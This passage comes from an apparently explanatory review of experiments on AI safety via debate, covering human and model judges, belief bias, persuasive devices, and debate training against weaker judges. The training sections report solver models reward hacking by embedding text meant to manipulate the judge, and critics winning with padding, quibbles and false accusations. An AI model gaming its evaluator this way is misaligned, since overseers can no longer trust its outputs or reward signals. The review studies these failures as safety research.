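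Michael and colleagues suggested that their debates worked better because they had no fixed length, and a debater who might always face another rebuttal has less reason to lie. Their judges made some mistakes by stopping too soon, and a quarter of the wrong verdicts in debates came after a single round. But the rebuttals in the two-turn experiment made almost no difference. AI judges haven't gained much from longer debates either. Khan and colleagues' AI judges did best after one or two rounds, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the same accuracy for one turn as for two. Length was probably not the main reason for the difference, though it might matter more for questions that take many steps to settle.

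Khan and colleagues ran debates with and without questions from the judge, and human judges were equally accurate in both. This surprised the researchers, because questions let judges direct the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. Questions are probably more useful in a technical debate like the one about complexity classes, where a judge can easily misunderstand what the debaters disagree about.

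In every experiment, judges could tell which quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues' debaters could misquote the story, but software marked each quotation as verified or unverified, and the researchers told judges to trust only the verified ones. They think their results depend on this check, because without it a dishonest debater could invent a story that supports the wrong answer and the judge couldn't detect it. In a survey of 16 of their judges, 81% said they relied mostly on the quotations. Poor choices of quotation by the honest debater contributed to 67% of the wrong verdicts in debates. Genuine quotations can also mislead judges. In the one-turn experiment, each extra quotation made judges about 4 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it came with.

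Differences in debating skill probably explain why GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo gave such different results. Michael and colleagues' GPT-4 debaters quoted 127 new characters per round, compared with 362 for the human debaters, and about a third of what GPT-4 quoted was repetition. GPT-4-Turbo, with 16 attempts at each argument, used the text much better. Both models date from 2023, so neither result is a good guide to how current models would debate.

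### What a hidden text can test

In these experiments, as in the MNIST game, the judge lacks information that the debaters have, but here the judge could get it by reading the story. Readers with unlimited time answer about 89% of the hard questions in the collection correctly, and they would probably do a little better on the questions used in the experiments, because the researchers chose the clearer ones.

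Most of the questions from 2018 remain open. No judge had to assess a step containing words they didn't understand. The OpenAI physics debates came closer to that, and their judges were often unreliable. The transcripts were also only about 900 to 1,000 words long, so judges could read each debate in full instead of in pieces.

There is a little more evidence about weighing several considerations. Michael and colleagues left out questions that one or two sentences of the story could settle, so their judges had to combine some evidence. In the two-turn experiment, the people who rated the arguments found the two sides more evenly matched on questions of interpretation, such as the mood of a story. A judge has to weigh evidence on those questions and can't just look for a decisive passage, but neither study reports how accurate judges were on them.

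Carro and colleagues, who hid no text, tested a capability gap more directly. Their human judges answered 41.3% of questions correctly before the debate and 57.6% after it, while consultancy brought no improvement. The gain is encouraging, but 57.6% is not much better than guessing between two answers, and people's existing beliefs about the topics also affected these figures. Carro and colleagues also cite Elasky and colleagues (2026), who found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

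The evidence for an answer about a story is usually somewhere in the text. Michael and colleagues point out that people build up other knowledge, such as an expert's intuition or a feel for a language, from a great many examples. A capable AI system may have learned patterns from millions of cases in the same way, so it could be right about a question but have no evidence short enough to show a judge.

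## Do a judge's prior beliefs and the style of argument decide the outcome?

Both affect the outcome without deciding it. In two experiments on factual claims, people who read a debate were right about ten percentage points more often than people who heard from a single adviser, but most of those who started with a wrong answer kept it. In a third experiment, rhetorical devices such as jargon and padding shifted verdicts by about nine points towards the side that used them, whether that side was right or wrong.

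### Belief bias

Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion seems true rather than whether it follows from the premises. For example, many people accept "Roses need water and flowers need water, so roses are flowers" but reject "Dogs need water and cats need water, so dogs are cats", even though both arguments have the same invalid form.

Irving and colleagues worried that a debater could win by opening with a falsehood the judge already believes. The opponent's rebuttal might rest on a premise that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Since a debate follows a single line of argument, the debaters may never defend that premise. Skilled debaters would also learn to try to change the judge's bias directly, which would help if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurt otherwise.

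The 2018 paper suggests five remedies:

- Take a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges.
- Find the people who judge well and give them more weight. Psychologists had partly predicted belief bias from tests of cognitive ability and open-mindedness.
- Change the instructions or the situation. People score higher on science tests when the instructions stress what they know over what they believe. The evidence on time pressure was mixed, and one experiment found, oddly, that strong negative emotions reduced the bias.
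- Work out which questions people judge badly, and don't trust their verdicts on those.
- Train the judges, or let them practise.

### Opposite beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, screened 650 people and chose 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. They decided whether specific claims were true, both before and after a session with OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a debate, two copies of the model argued for "true" and "false" over three rounds, citing sources, and the judge could question either. In consultancy, one copy argued for an answer that was right about half the time. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

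| Judges | Debate, before and after | Consultancy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

The two groups started out almost equally accurate, because a general outlook is a poor guide to specific claims. For example, a firm believer in masks might easily misjudge one of the claims, that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones.

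Debate raised accuracy by seven points among both mainstream and sceptical judges. Its advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, but this difference comes entirely from the consultancy sessions. The 4.7-point advantage could be due to chance, and so could the difference between the two groups (*p* = 0.13). These results therefore don't show that debate works less well on sceptics.

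A lone consultant was very persuasive. Judges were right 84% of the time when the consultant argued for the truth and 37% of the time when it argued for a falsehood, so they accepted the false answer in nearly two thirds of the latter sessions.

Judges were also overconfident. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability a judge gives and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower is better, and someone who always said 50% would score 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancy, in which they heard only one adviser, so after consultancy they did worse than if they had always said 50%.

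### Topics that few people know about

Most people had opinions about COVID-19 before taking part. The October 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues used less familiar topics, such as mirror-image molecules and very fast supercomputers. Its 507 participants each attended only one session.

Participants first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have or haven't built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. They then answered a narrower question, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or paid for research and gave up. People who doubt that such aircraft exist will tend to choose the second answer, which is false. Participants answered again after reading a debate or questioning a consultant.

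Each debater had to argue from the general statement that matched its answer, so the liar in this example had to claim that supersonic airliners never worked, despite Concorde. The rule probably helped the honest side, because a liar free to choose its own claim could have told a smaller, more plausible lie.

In the debate group, 38 of 92 people (41.3%) were right beforehand and 53 (57.6%) were right afterwards. In the consultancy group, the number fell from 41 of 80 (51.25%) to 39 (48.75%). The statistical tests for these main results compare each group with its own starting point. Final accuracy differed by 8.9 points between the groups, and with so few people, chance alone would produce a gap that large about a quarter of the time.

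The unequal starting points also bias the comparison in favour of debate. Sixty per cent of the consultancy group started with the correct general belief, compared with 51% of the debate group. A group that starts lower has more room to improve. And if people are partly guessing, a group that scored low by chance will tend to score higher when asked again.

Two more groups in the same experiment also read debates and answered again before a discussion. Accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% in one and from 50.5% to 54.3% in the other. Across all three groups, which included 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. Ten percentage points is therefore a better estimate of the gain than sixteen, and a gain of that size among so many people is very unlikely to be due to chance.

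The next table shows how often people changed their minds in each direction. The figures for Rahman and colleagues cover mainstream judges only.

| Experiment | Format | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 36% | 42% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 13% | 43% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Consultancy | 44% | 41% |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Debate, all three groups | 16% | 35% |

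People corrected wrong answers about as often after consultancy as after a debate. Debate's whole advantage was that people kept more of their right answers. A lone consultant talks people out of both true and false beliefs, and an opponent mostly protects the true ones. Similarly, in Ruzak's digit game, the second player mainly stopped the first from exploiting the judge.

This is only partly reassuring about belief bias. Among people in the debate group who held the wrong general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, a large improvement but still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

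These rates also allow a fairer comparison between the formats. If both groups had started at 50%, about 59% would have been right after a debate and 49% after consultancy. Because the consultancy group had only 80 people, the margin of error on that 10-point gap is about 12 points, so this experiment doesn't quite establish that debate beats consultancy. But the gaps were similar for COVID-19 claims and in two experiments with hidden stories, and the four results together are more convincing than any one alone.

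Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 after debates. People's confidence after a debate somewhat predicted whether they were right. Keeping only verdicts given with at least 75% confidence raised accuracy from 61% to 74%, which gives some support to setting aside the questions people judge badly.

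Carro and colleagues also tested whether people learned anything from a debate that they could apply to a different question on the same topic. In a separate group of 89 people, accuracy was 50.6% on the first question and 58.4% on the second, a difference too small to distinguish from chance in a group of that size.

### Votes and discussions

People did best when their verdicts were combined by vote. Carro and colleagues put existing verdicts into 72 groups of three, each from people who had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the person's confidence raised those figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. That is a difference of only two groups, so weighted voting may not be better.

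Majority voting was only about four points more accurate than one person after the debate, for three times the work. If each of three people is independently right 58.6% of the time, their majority will be right 62.8% of the time, which is almost exactly what happened. The 19-point rise makes the benefit of voting look larger because a majority vote exaggerates whichever way people lean. Most individuals were wrong before the debate, so the majorities were wrong even more often and started from a lower score.

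The same thing happens when judges share a belief. Groups in which most people held the correct general belief reached 83% after the debate, compared with 42% for groups in which most held the wrong one. Voting works well for correcting scattered mistakes but poorly when most judges share a misconception.

Discussion did not clearly improve judges' accuracy. In one condition, two to four people discussed the debate for up to ten minutes after reading it, with a coordinator present. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another, each person talked with two AI models that took opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, though the increase could be due to chance.

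Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata argued in 2026 that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. Adding judges helps less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge has a 10% chance of misjudging a claim. If the mistakes are independent, a majority of three will be wrong 2.8% of the time and a majority of seven about 0.3% of the time. If all the judges misjudge the same 10% of claims, a jury of any size will get those claims wrong. A skilled liar would steer the debate towards one of them, as in the prime-counting example.

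For this reason, Voudouris and colleagues want to know how juries do on the worst claims a debater could reach, which an average over typical claims doesn't measure. The debaters in the 2026 experiment argued for fixed statements and didn't know what the judge believed, so they had little opportunity to look for shared mistakes. The voting results show that juries help with ordinary errors, but juries have yet to face a debater who looks for mistakes the jurors share.

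### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to eight AI models. This table gives the models' accuracy when the researchers hadn't told them what to believe.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
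| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. The larger models probably had most of the facts already, so a debate could do little except make their judgments less accurate. The three small models did worse after debates, mainly because they favoured whichever argument came first. Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second.

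To imitate people with a mistaken outlook, the researchers told some AI judges to hold the wrong general belief. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy then fell from 13.1% to 8.1% after debates but rose from 11% to 21% after consultancy. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after debates. The researchers instructed each model to answer from its assigned perspective, but also to change its mind if given strong reasons. A model that kept its view may only have been following the first instruction, so these results are weak evidence about belief bias in models and even weaker evidence about people.

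Rahman and colleagues found that role-play had the opposite effect. They gave GPT-4o personas that matched their human judges in age, education, politics and views on COVID-19. After debates, these simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona scored 69.8%, and the human judges scored 70.1%. It isn't clear why a persona would make the model more accurate.

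The simulated judges were also poor substitutes for the people they imitated. After debates, a persona judge gave the same verdict as its human counterpart 66.1% of the time, and a judge without a persona did so 67.9% of the time. Because the human and persona judges were both usually right, they would have agreed on about 61% of verdicts even if their mistakes were unrelated.

Panels of models gained little. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 that had to reach a consensus fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during their discussion, and voting by seven copies did not significantly beat voting by three. A mixed panel of seven, drawn from five different models, improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion, while seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. This fits the case for diverse juries, but the mixed panels also had different personas, so the mix of models may not have caused the improvement.

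### Persuasive style

The style of an argument can mislead a judge even when the judge has no prior opinion about the subject. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* with 369 people and four detective stories. Each person read one debate without seeing the story. One side accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had blamed.

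In most debates, one side used one of four devices: technical jargon, extra length, faulty logic, or constant references to its opening facts. That side was truthful in half of these debates and mistaken in the other half. Seventy-two people read versions in which neither side used a device.

The devices shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for single devices ranged from 7.1 points for faulty logic to 11.1 for extra length, but none was statistically significant because only about 75 people saw each device. The experiment therefore did not show that any particular device, such as jargon or extra length, works.

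The shift was also uneven between first and second speakers. Judges chose the first speaker 66.9% of the time when that speaker used a device and 49.7% of the time when the opponent did. The 8.6 points are half of this gap. In the plain debates, judges chose the first speaker 70.8% of the time. Compared with that rate, the devices helped second speakers a lot but didn't help first speakers, though the plain debates had too few readers to rule out chance.

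Liu and colleagues also had six AI models judge each debate, and kept it only if the device had swayed at least one model towards the debater using it and none away. The 8.6 points are therefore closer to the effect of jargon or padding after someone has searched for versions that work than to their typical effect. This selection makes the result more relevant to debate training, which also favours whatever wins, but the experiment can't show whether debaters would discover such devices without being told to use them.

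The judges' accuracy is more worrying. They were right about 51% of the time in both the plain debates and the others, so telling the truth gave a debater little or no advantage. Among judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy ranged from 72% on one story to 29% on another. The researchers had deliberately chosen innocent suspects who looked guilty, and the judges, unlike those in the hidden-story experiments, had no verified quotations to rely on. Judges who are close to guessing are presumably also easier to sway.

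The 30% of judges who could say which side had used a device chose that side less often than the other judges did (48% against 63%), but they were no more accurate. They were asked about the device after giving their verdict, so some may just have called the side they had rejected biased. Experience of judging or taking part in debates made no clear difference either, which weakens the case for choosing judges by their experience.

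The 56 people who based their verdict on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for everyone else. But 53 of the 56 had read the two easier stories, so the gap doesn't show that judges should be told to rely on physical evidence.

If only liars used the devices, the nine points could wipe out most of the ten-point gain from debates on science and technology. But in self-play both debaters would learn whatever style wins, so the devices might roughly cancel out. The true argument would then keep its advantage, though the judge would have a lot of padding to read. This is a guess, because Liu and colleagues never gave devices to both sides at once. It also assumes that a style helps true and false arguments equally, but faulty logic, for example, seems more useful to a liar.

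### Who speaks first

Judges in the detective experiment were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this to speaking order, but the truthful side always spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two. The 22-point difference may only mean that the stories in which it spoke first were easier for people.

Model judges have shown order effects in both directions. The small models in the 2026 experiment favoured the first argument when the debaters wrote at the same time. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), the debaters took turns, and the second could answer the first within each round. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, favoured the second debater in five of six pairings of models.

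When the debaters write simultaneously, showing each debate in both orders deals with any effect of order on the judge. This doesn't work when they take turns, because the second debater's replies make no sense if they come first. Simultaneous turns therefore look like the safer design, at least until somebody tests the effect of order on human judges, using the same stories in both orders.

### Debaters who choose their side

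Debaters who choose their own side, as in the original proposal, might win easily by picking the answer the judge already believes.

In a 2025 experiment, Carro and colleagues recorded where four models stood on 145 moral and other contested questions, keeping only questions on which each model gave a consistent answer. They then described a judge with the opposite outlook and asked the models to choose a side to defend. The models often chose the judge's side over their own, but they rarely argued against their own view when they had no information about the judge.

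This is close to the behaviour that "AI safety via debate" (2018) warned about, and experiments that assign debaters their sides can't detect it. An opponent might still beat a debater who flatters the judge by defending the better answer. But that only works on judges who can be persuaded to change their minds, and the results on factual claims suggest that most can't.

The models were more persuasive when they defended their own view. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that a model holds the view that is easier to defend, and that the judge, another language model, tends to share it. The judge chose the same side of a given question in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing. Puzzlingly, when a different model compared single arguments, it rated those that went against the debater's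 own view as clearer and more relevant.

### Moral questions

Irving and colleagues thought a reader might accept that debate works for cats and dogs but doubt that it can correct people's mistaken moral sentiments on harder questions. They proposed choosing a subject on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, then checking whether the bias shrinks as debates go from one step to two or three.

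Very little work has followed. The 2025 experiment comes closest, but it had no human judges, and because its questions have no agreed answers, it could measure who won but not whether the better answer won. The COVID-19 study and the 2026 experiment used factual claims for this reason. Carro and colleagues say they plan a separate paper on subjective questions that would measure bias and fairness instead of accuracy.

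A test of that kind doesn't require knowing the right answer. With the identical CVs from Irving's example, the gap between the responses to different names measures the bias. Researchers could have people assess such pairs alone, after hearing one adviser, and after a debate, and see whether the gap closes. This would detect only moral errors that show up as inconsistency, so it would miss a mistaken value that people apply evenly to everyone.

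## What happens when models are trained to debate before a weaker model judge?

In the strongest test so far, reported by Kenton and colleagues in August 2026, a model trained through debate solved 74.7% of hard mathematics problems at its peak, compared with 72.6% for a model trained without a critic. The judge also stayed reliable for longer with debate training. But the critics had to be brief, because critics that could write as much as they liked soon learned to win by exploiting the judge.

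### Why models do most of the judging

Training models to debate takes more verdicts than people can supply. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes a fairly small experiment in which a model argued both sides of 1,252 questions. For each side, the model wrote two opening speeches and two follow-ups to each opening. This gave four finished debates per side, or 10,016 verdicts in total, and the researchers collected two sets of this size. At ten minutes per debate, one person would need about 3,300 hours to judge both sets.

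Irving and colleagues wanted a model to predict people's verdicts. They argued that this model could be weaker than the debaters because judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. Developers could check its predictions by showing the same debates to people. Many later experiments have instead used an existing language model as the judge. These experiments can test whether a weak judge can supervise a stronger model, but not whether that judge is a good substitute for a person. A judge that isn't updated during training also repeats its mistakes, and a debater in training has thousands of chances to find them.

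### The worries from 2018

Irving and colleagues feared a cycle in which honest debaters lose the ability to answer lies and lying starts to win again. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents this. The first version of AlphaGo used such a pool, but its successors became stronger without one.

Real models never reach optimal play, so it also matters how debaters behave when they only come close. They might be honest but overlook some arguments, or they might mislead the judge whenever that works slightly better than honesty. Irving and colleagues hoped that debaters would be honest but called this hope "far from a solid argument".

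When only winning counts, a losing debater has an added reason to bluff, even in a way that will probably weaken its case. A losing Go player may start a reckless fight for the same reason, though it will probably make the defeat heavier. Irving and colleagues suggested graded scores, so that a bluff that usually weakens the debater's case also lowers its average reward.

Finally, the game rewards debaters for being convincing, which seems to train them to deceive. Irving and colleagues replied that agents trained alone already learn to exploit their reward signals. Debate at least rewards an opponent for exposing the deception. But the opponent also earns its reward by convincing the judge, whether or not its criticism is true.

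### Early training runs

Ansh Radhakrishnan described one of the first attempts in a 2023 progress update from Anthropic. A version of Anthropic's Claude 2 argued for both answers to questions about a story that the judge couldn't see. Neither debater saw the other's argument. Radhakrishnan also trained the judge on the correct answers, and its accuracy on new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A judge that saw no arguments stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had become better at reading debates, not just at guessing which answers tend to be right. But more skilful debaters did not clearly make the judge more accurate, and the judge did much worse when the debater arguing for the wrong answer was the stronger one.

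In the 2024 experiment, the researchers first trained GPT-4-Turbo to judge, using human verdicts from earlier experiments. They then kept the judge fixed while they trained a much smaller model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to win debates in front of it. The judge became about 4 percentage points more accurate as the debaters improved, but there was no such gain when a consultant was trained instead.

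The trained debater also quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, while the consultant quoted fewer. With GPT-4o as a second judge, the debaters' win rates with the two judges correlated at 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The consultants seem to have learned what worked on one particular judge and the debaters something more general, though the two judges are models from the same company and may share weaknesses.

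In both experiments, the debaters' advantage was that they could read a text the judge could not. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested weak judges on a wider range of tasks, without training the debaters. Debate did well when the judge lacked the text, but its gains were smaller and less consistent in areas such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge and debaters saw the same material.

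### A solver, a critic and a frozen judge

The August 2026 experiment hid no text from the judge and used problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for school students. As with the classifier trained on MNIST debates, the aim was a model that answers better than its judge can.

The debaters were copies of a model in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge got 66.7% of the held-out problems right on its own. The larger model started slightly below that level but passed it after a little training.

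One copy, as Alice, solved each problem, and another, as Bob, wrote a short critique of her solution. Both reasoned in private before writing. The frozen judge then cast eight votes on Alice's final answer. Her reward was *r*, the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was 1 − *r*.

The two rewards add up to 1 instead of 0, but subtracting ½ from each would make the game zero-sum without changing either debater's best move. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to measure accuracy.

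The experiments compared debate with two other kinds of training. In the first, Bob took no part and the judge read only Alice's solution. In the second, Alice received a reward of 1 if her final answer matched the known answer and 0 if it didn't, which gives a rough upper limit on what a perfect judge could achieve.

| Training | Runs | Peak accuracy on new problems | Lower end of the 95% interval |
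|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge and critic (debate) | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Known answers | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

Replacing the known answers with a weak judge lowered the score from 77.30% to 72.63%, a drop of 4.67 percentage points. Adding a critic raised it to 74.74%, so debate recovered 2.11 points, or about 45% of the gap.

That percentage is rough, because the ceiling comes from a single run. If the true ceiling were 1.4 points below 77.3%, at 75.9%, debate would have recovered about 65% of the gap, and if it were 1.4 points above, at 78.7%, about a third. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because it treats several solutions to the same problem as independent evidence.

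### Why a stable judge matters more than the peak

Without a critic, Alice's reward kept rising after her accuracy had started to fall. She was reward hacking, gaining reward by exploiting the judge's errors instead of solving more problems.

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely its verdicts match the truth. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. Let *TP* and *FP* be the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions that the judge accepts, and *TN* and *FN* the numbers of incorrect and correct solutions that it rejects:

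MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

In a hypothetical case, Alice writes 100 solutions, 70 of them correct, and then learns to fool the judge without getting better at mathematics.

| | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted | Alice's average reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
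| After | 69 of 70 | 25 of 30 | 0.94 | 0.29 |

A developer who saw only the reward would think that training was going well.

Something similar happened in the runs without a critic, where the judge's MCC fell steadily. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained text meant to manipulate the judge, and by 60% nearly all did. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, MCC stayed stable for much longer, accuracy stayed close to its peak, and Alice did not develop the same manipulative habits.

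The comparison of peaks therefore makes training without a critic look better than it would be in practice. Kenton and colleagues could find its peak because they had the answers. On a question with no known answer, a developer would not know to stop at 72.6% and would probably train past it. Debate is more useful in that situation because stopping late does less harm.

Part of the delay may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep debate training stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice to solve problems. A model that learned this slowly without a critic would presumably also have taken longer to go wrong. Slower learning less obviously explains the higher peak or the difference in Alice's behaviour.

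Ways of fooling a judge also seem to carry over easily from one question to another. Kenton and colleagues repeated some of the training with only a fifth of the problems. The model trained on known answers did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones, while the model trained by the judge showed a much smaller gap in reward between the two. They suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a model could learn a habit from a few questions on which the judge is easy to fool and use it on all the others.

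Kenton and colleagues also made the judge weaker by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than 50 words. This judge deteriorated quickly without a critic and more slowly with one. It deteriorated least when Alice could also reply to Bob, although a reply had not helped the normal judge. With the reply, Alice was nearly as accurate as she had been under the normal judge with a critique alone.

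### Did the players go round in circles?

Stable scores don't rule out cycling, since two players can keep changing strategies and still win equally often. Kenton and colleagues therefore had versions of Alice play against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved against a fixed Bob for roughly the first 40% of training, and Bob improved against a fixed Alice for roughly the first 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and they showed no clear cycling.

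This is encouraging, but the opponents came from nearby points in training, so a slow cycle could have gone undetected. The game may also be less prone to the cycle that Irving and colleagues described, because Alice still got about a quarter of the problems wrong at her best, which gave Bob plenty of errors to practise on. A harder test would use two debaters that are almost always right.

In another set of runs, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower, but training brought it back to about the usual peak, with or without a critic. Solving the problem was evidently an easier way to earn reward than defending a deliberate mistake. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test. If a model had learned to pursue a goal of its own, that goal might be harder to train away than an instruction in its prompt.

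### Critics that exploit the judge

In early runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques grew much longer, and he soon won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favor whoever wrote more. If Bob wins whether or not Alice is right, her correct solutions get no more reward than her wrong ones, so training doesn't push her toward correct solutions.

Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalising Bob for going over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. Training went similarly under all three limits, although at 150 words Bob became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. The limit stops Bob from fully explaining a subtle error, even when a fuller explanation would help the judge. Kenton and colleagues think that with current models and rules, debaters will exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

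Bob still argued dishonestly under the limit. In most runs, his instructions were to confirm correct solutions and criticise only errors that mattered. Early on, he often conceded that Alice was right, but by the end he rarely did, because conceding brought him almost no reward. He learned to point out steps that she had skipped, which is useful, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem. In front of the weakened judge, he often made false accusations, and the judge often accepted them.

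Alice's answers improved anyway. The experiment therefore supports debate as a way to train the model that answers, but offers much less support for the hope that both debaters will tell the truth. Bob's dishonesty may be tolerable if a user only takes Alice's opening answer, but it is a bigger problem for someone who reads the debate to check that answer.

Bob probably wasn't held back by a lack of ability. Kenton and colleagues trained him separately, this time using the known answers. He learned reasonably well when they rewarded him for correctly saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for getting the judge to reach the true verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent for him to learn from, or too reluctant to change its verdict.

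Wells and colleagues (2026) reported a similar experiment on the forum LessWrong. As Kenton and colleagues summarise it, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticism, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

The solver could keep improving because correct solutions only had to win more often than incorrect ones. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of incorrect ones, for example, most correct solutions lose, but they still receive four times as much reward on average, so training continues to favour them. This stops working if the critic becomes so persuasive that both rates fall to nearly zero.

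Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Wells and colleagues mainly to the choice of task. Wells and colleagues used easier mathematics problems, most of which their model could already solve and check before training, so they restricted its reasoning to 768 tokens (a few hundred words) to leave room for improvement. Kenton and colleagues used harder problems and a more capable model, and both players could still improve at mathematics. A critic that can't get much better at finding errors may improve more easily at persuasion.

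But the critique limits probably matter as much. Kenton and colleagues found that their critic came to dominate when it could write freely, even with the harder problems and the stronger model. Both experiments therefore suggest that an unrestrained critic tends to exploit a weak judge. Wells and colleagues also saw the judge get worse, though more gradually, when it was the same model as the debaters. A stronger judge may only delay the problem, but their results come from a single random seed.

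### When a critic helps

A critic can help only if it gives the judge information it lacks and the judge uses that information. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this without any training. A stronger model proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of that model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged the answer. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the proposer's output.

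The researchers scored the judges out of 100 using macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. They also read samples of the judges' correct verdicts to see how often the judges had checked the answers for themselves.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Change in score with a critic | Judge checked for itself, without critic → with critic |
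|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |

The critic clearly helped in three of the five pairings. (The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions.) In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the criticism as a claim to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less of its own checking when it had a critic.

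A large gap in general ability was not enough for the critic to help. Qwen3.5-35B solved 65% of the programming problems by itself and its judge solved 52%, a gap of 13 points, yet the critic didn't help. The larger Qwen model was only about 9 points ahead of its judge, and the critic helped a lot. With only five pairings, this explanation is still a hypothesis. Both conditions also failed in the same two pairings, so we can't tell from this experiment which matters more.

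Most of the benefit came from the judge accepting fewer wrong answers, with a drop of 7 to 10 percentage points in the three successful pairings. Elasky and colleagues consider accepting a wrong answer the more important error to prevent in training, because rewarding a wrong answer teaches the model to repeat it, while failing to reward a right one only misses a chance to reinforce it.

### Does the critic need training too?

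If a good critic is enough, developers could save a lot of effort by leaving it fixed and training only the solver. Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, examined this in 2026 using a substitute for training that takes fewer resources. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker model scored each solution with each of its critiques.

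They then calculated what would happen if Alice drew *n* of the *N* solutions at random, with repeats allowed, and submitted the one with the best score. If *r* is a solution's rank, with *N* the best, the probability that she submits it is

(*r*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ

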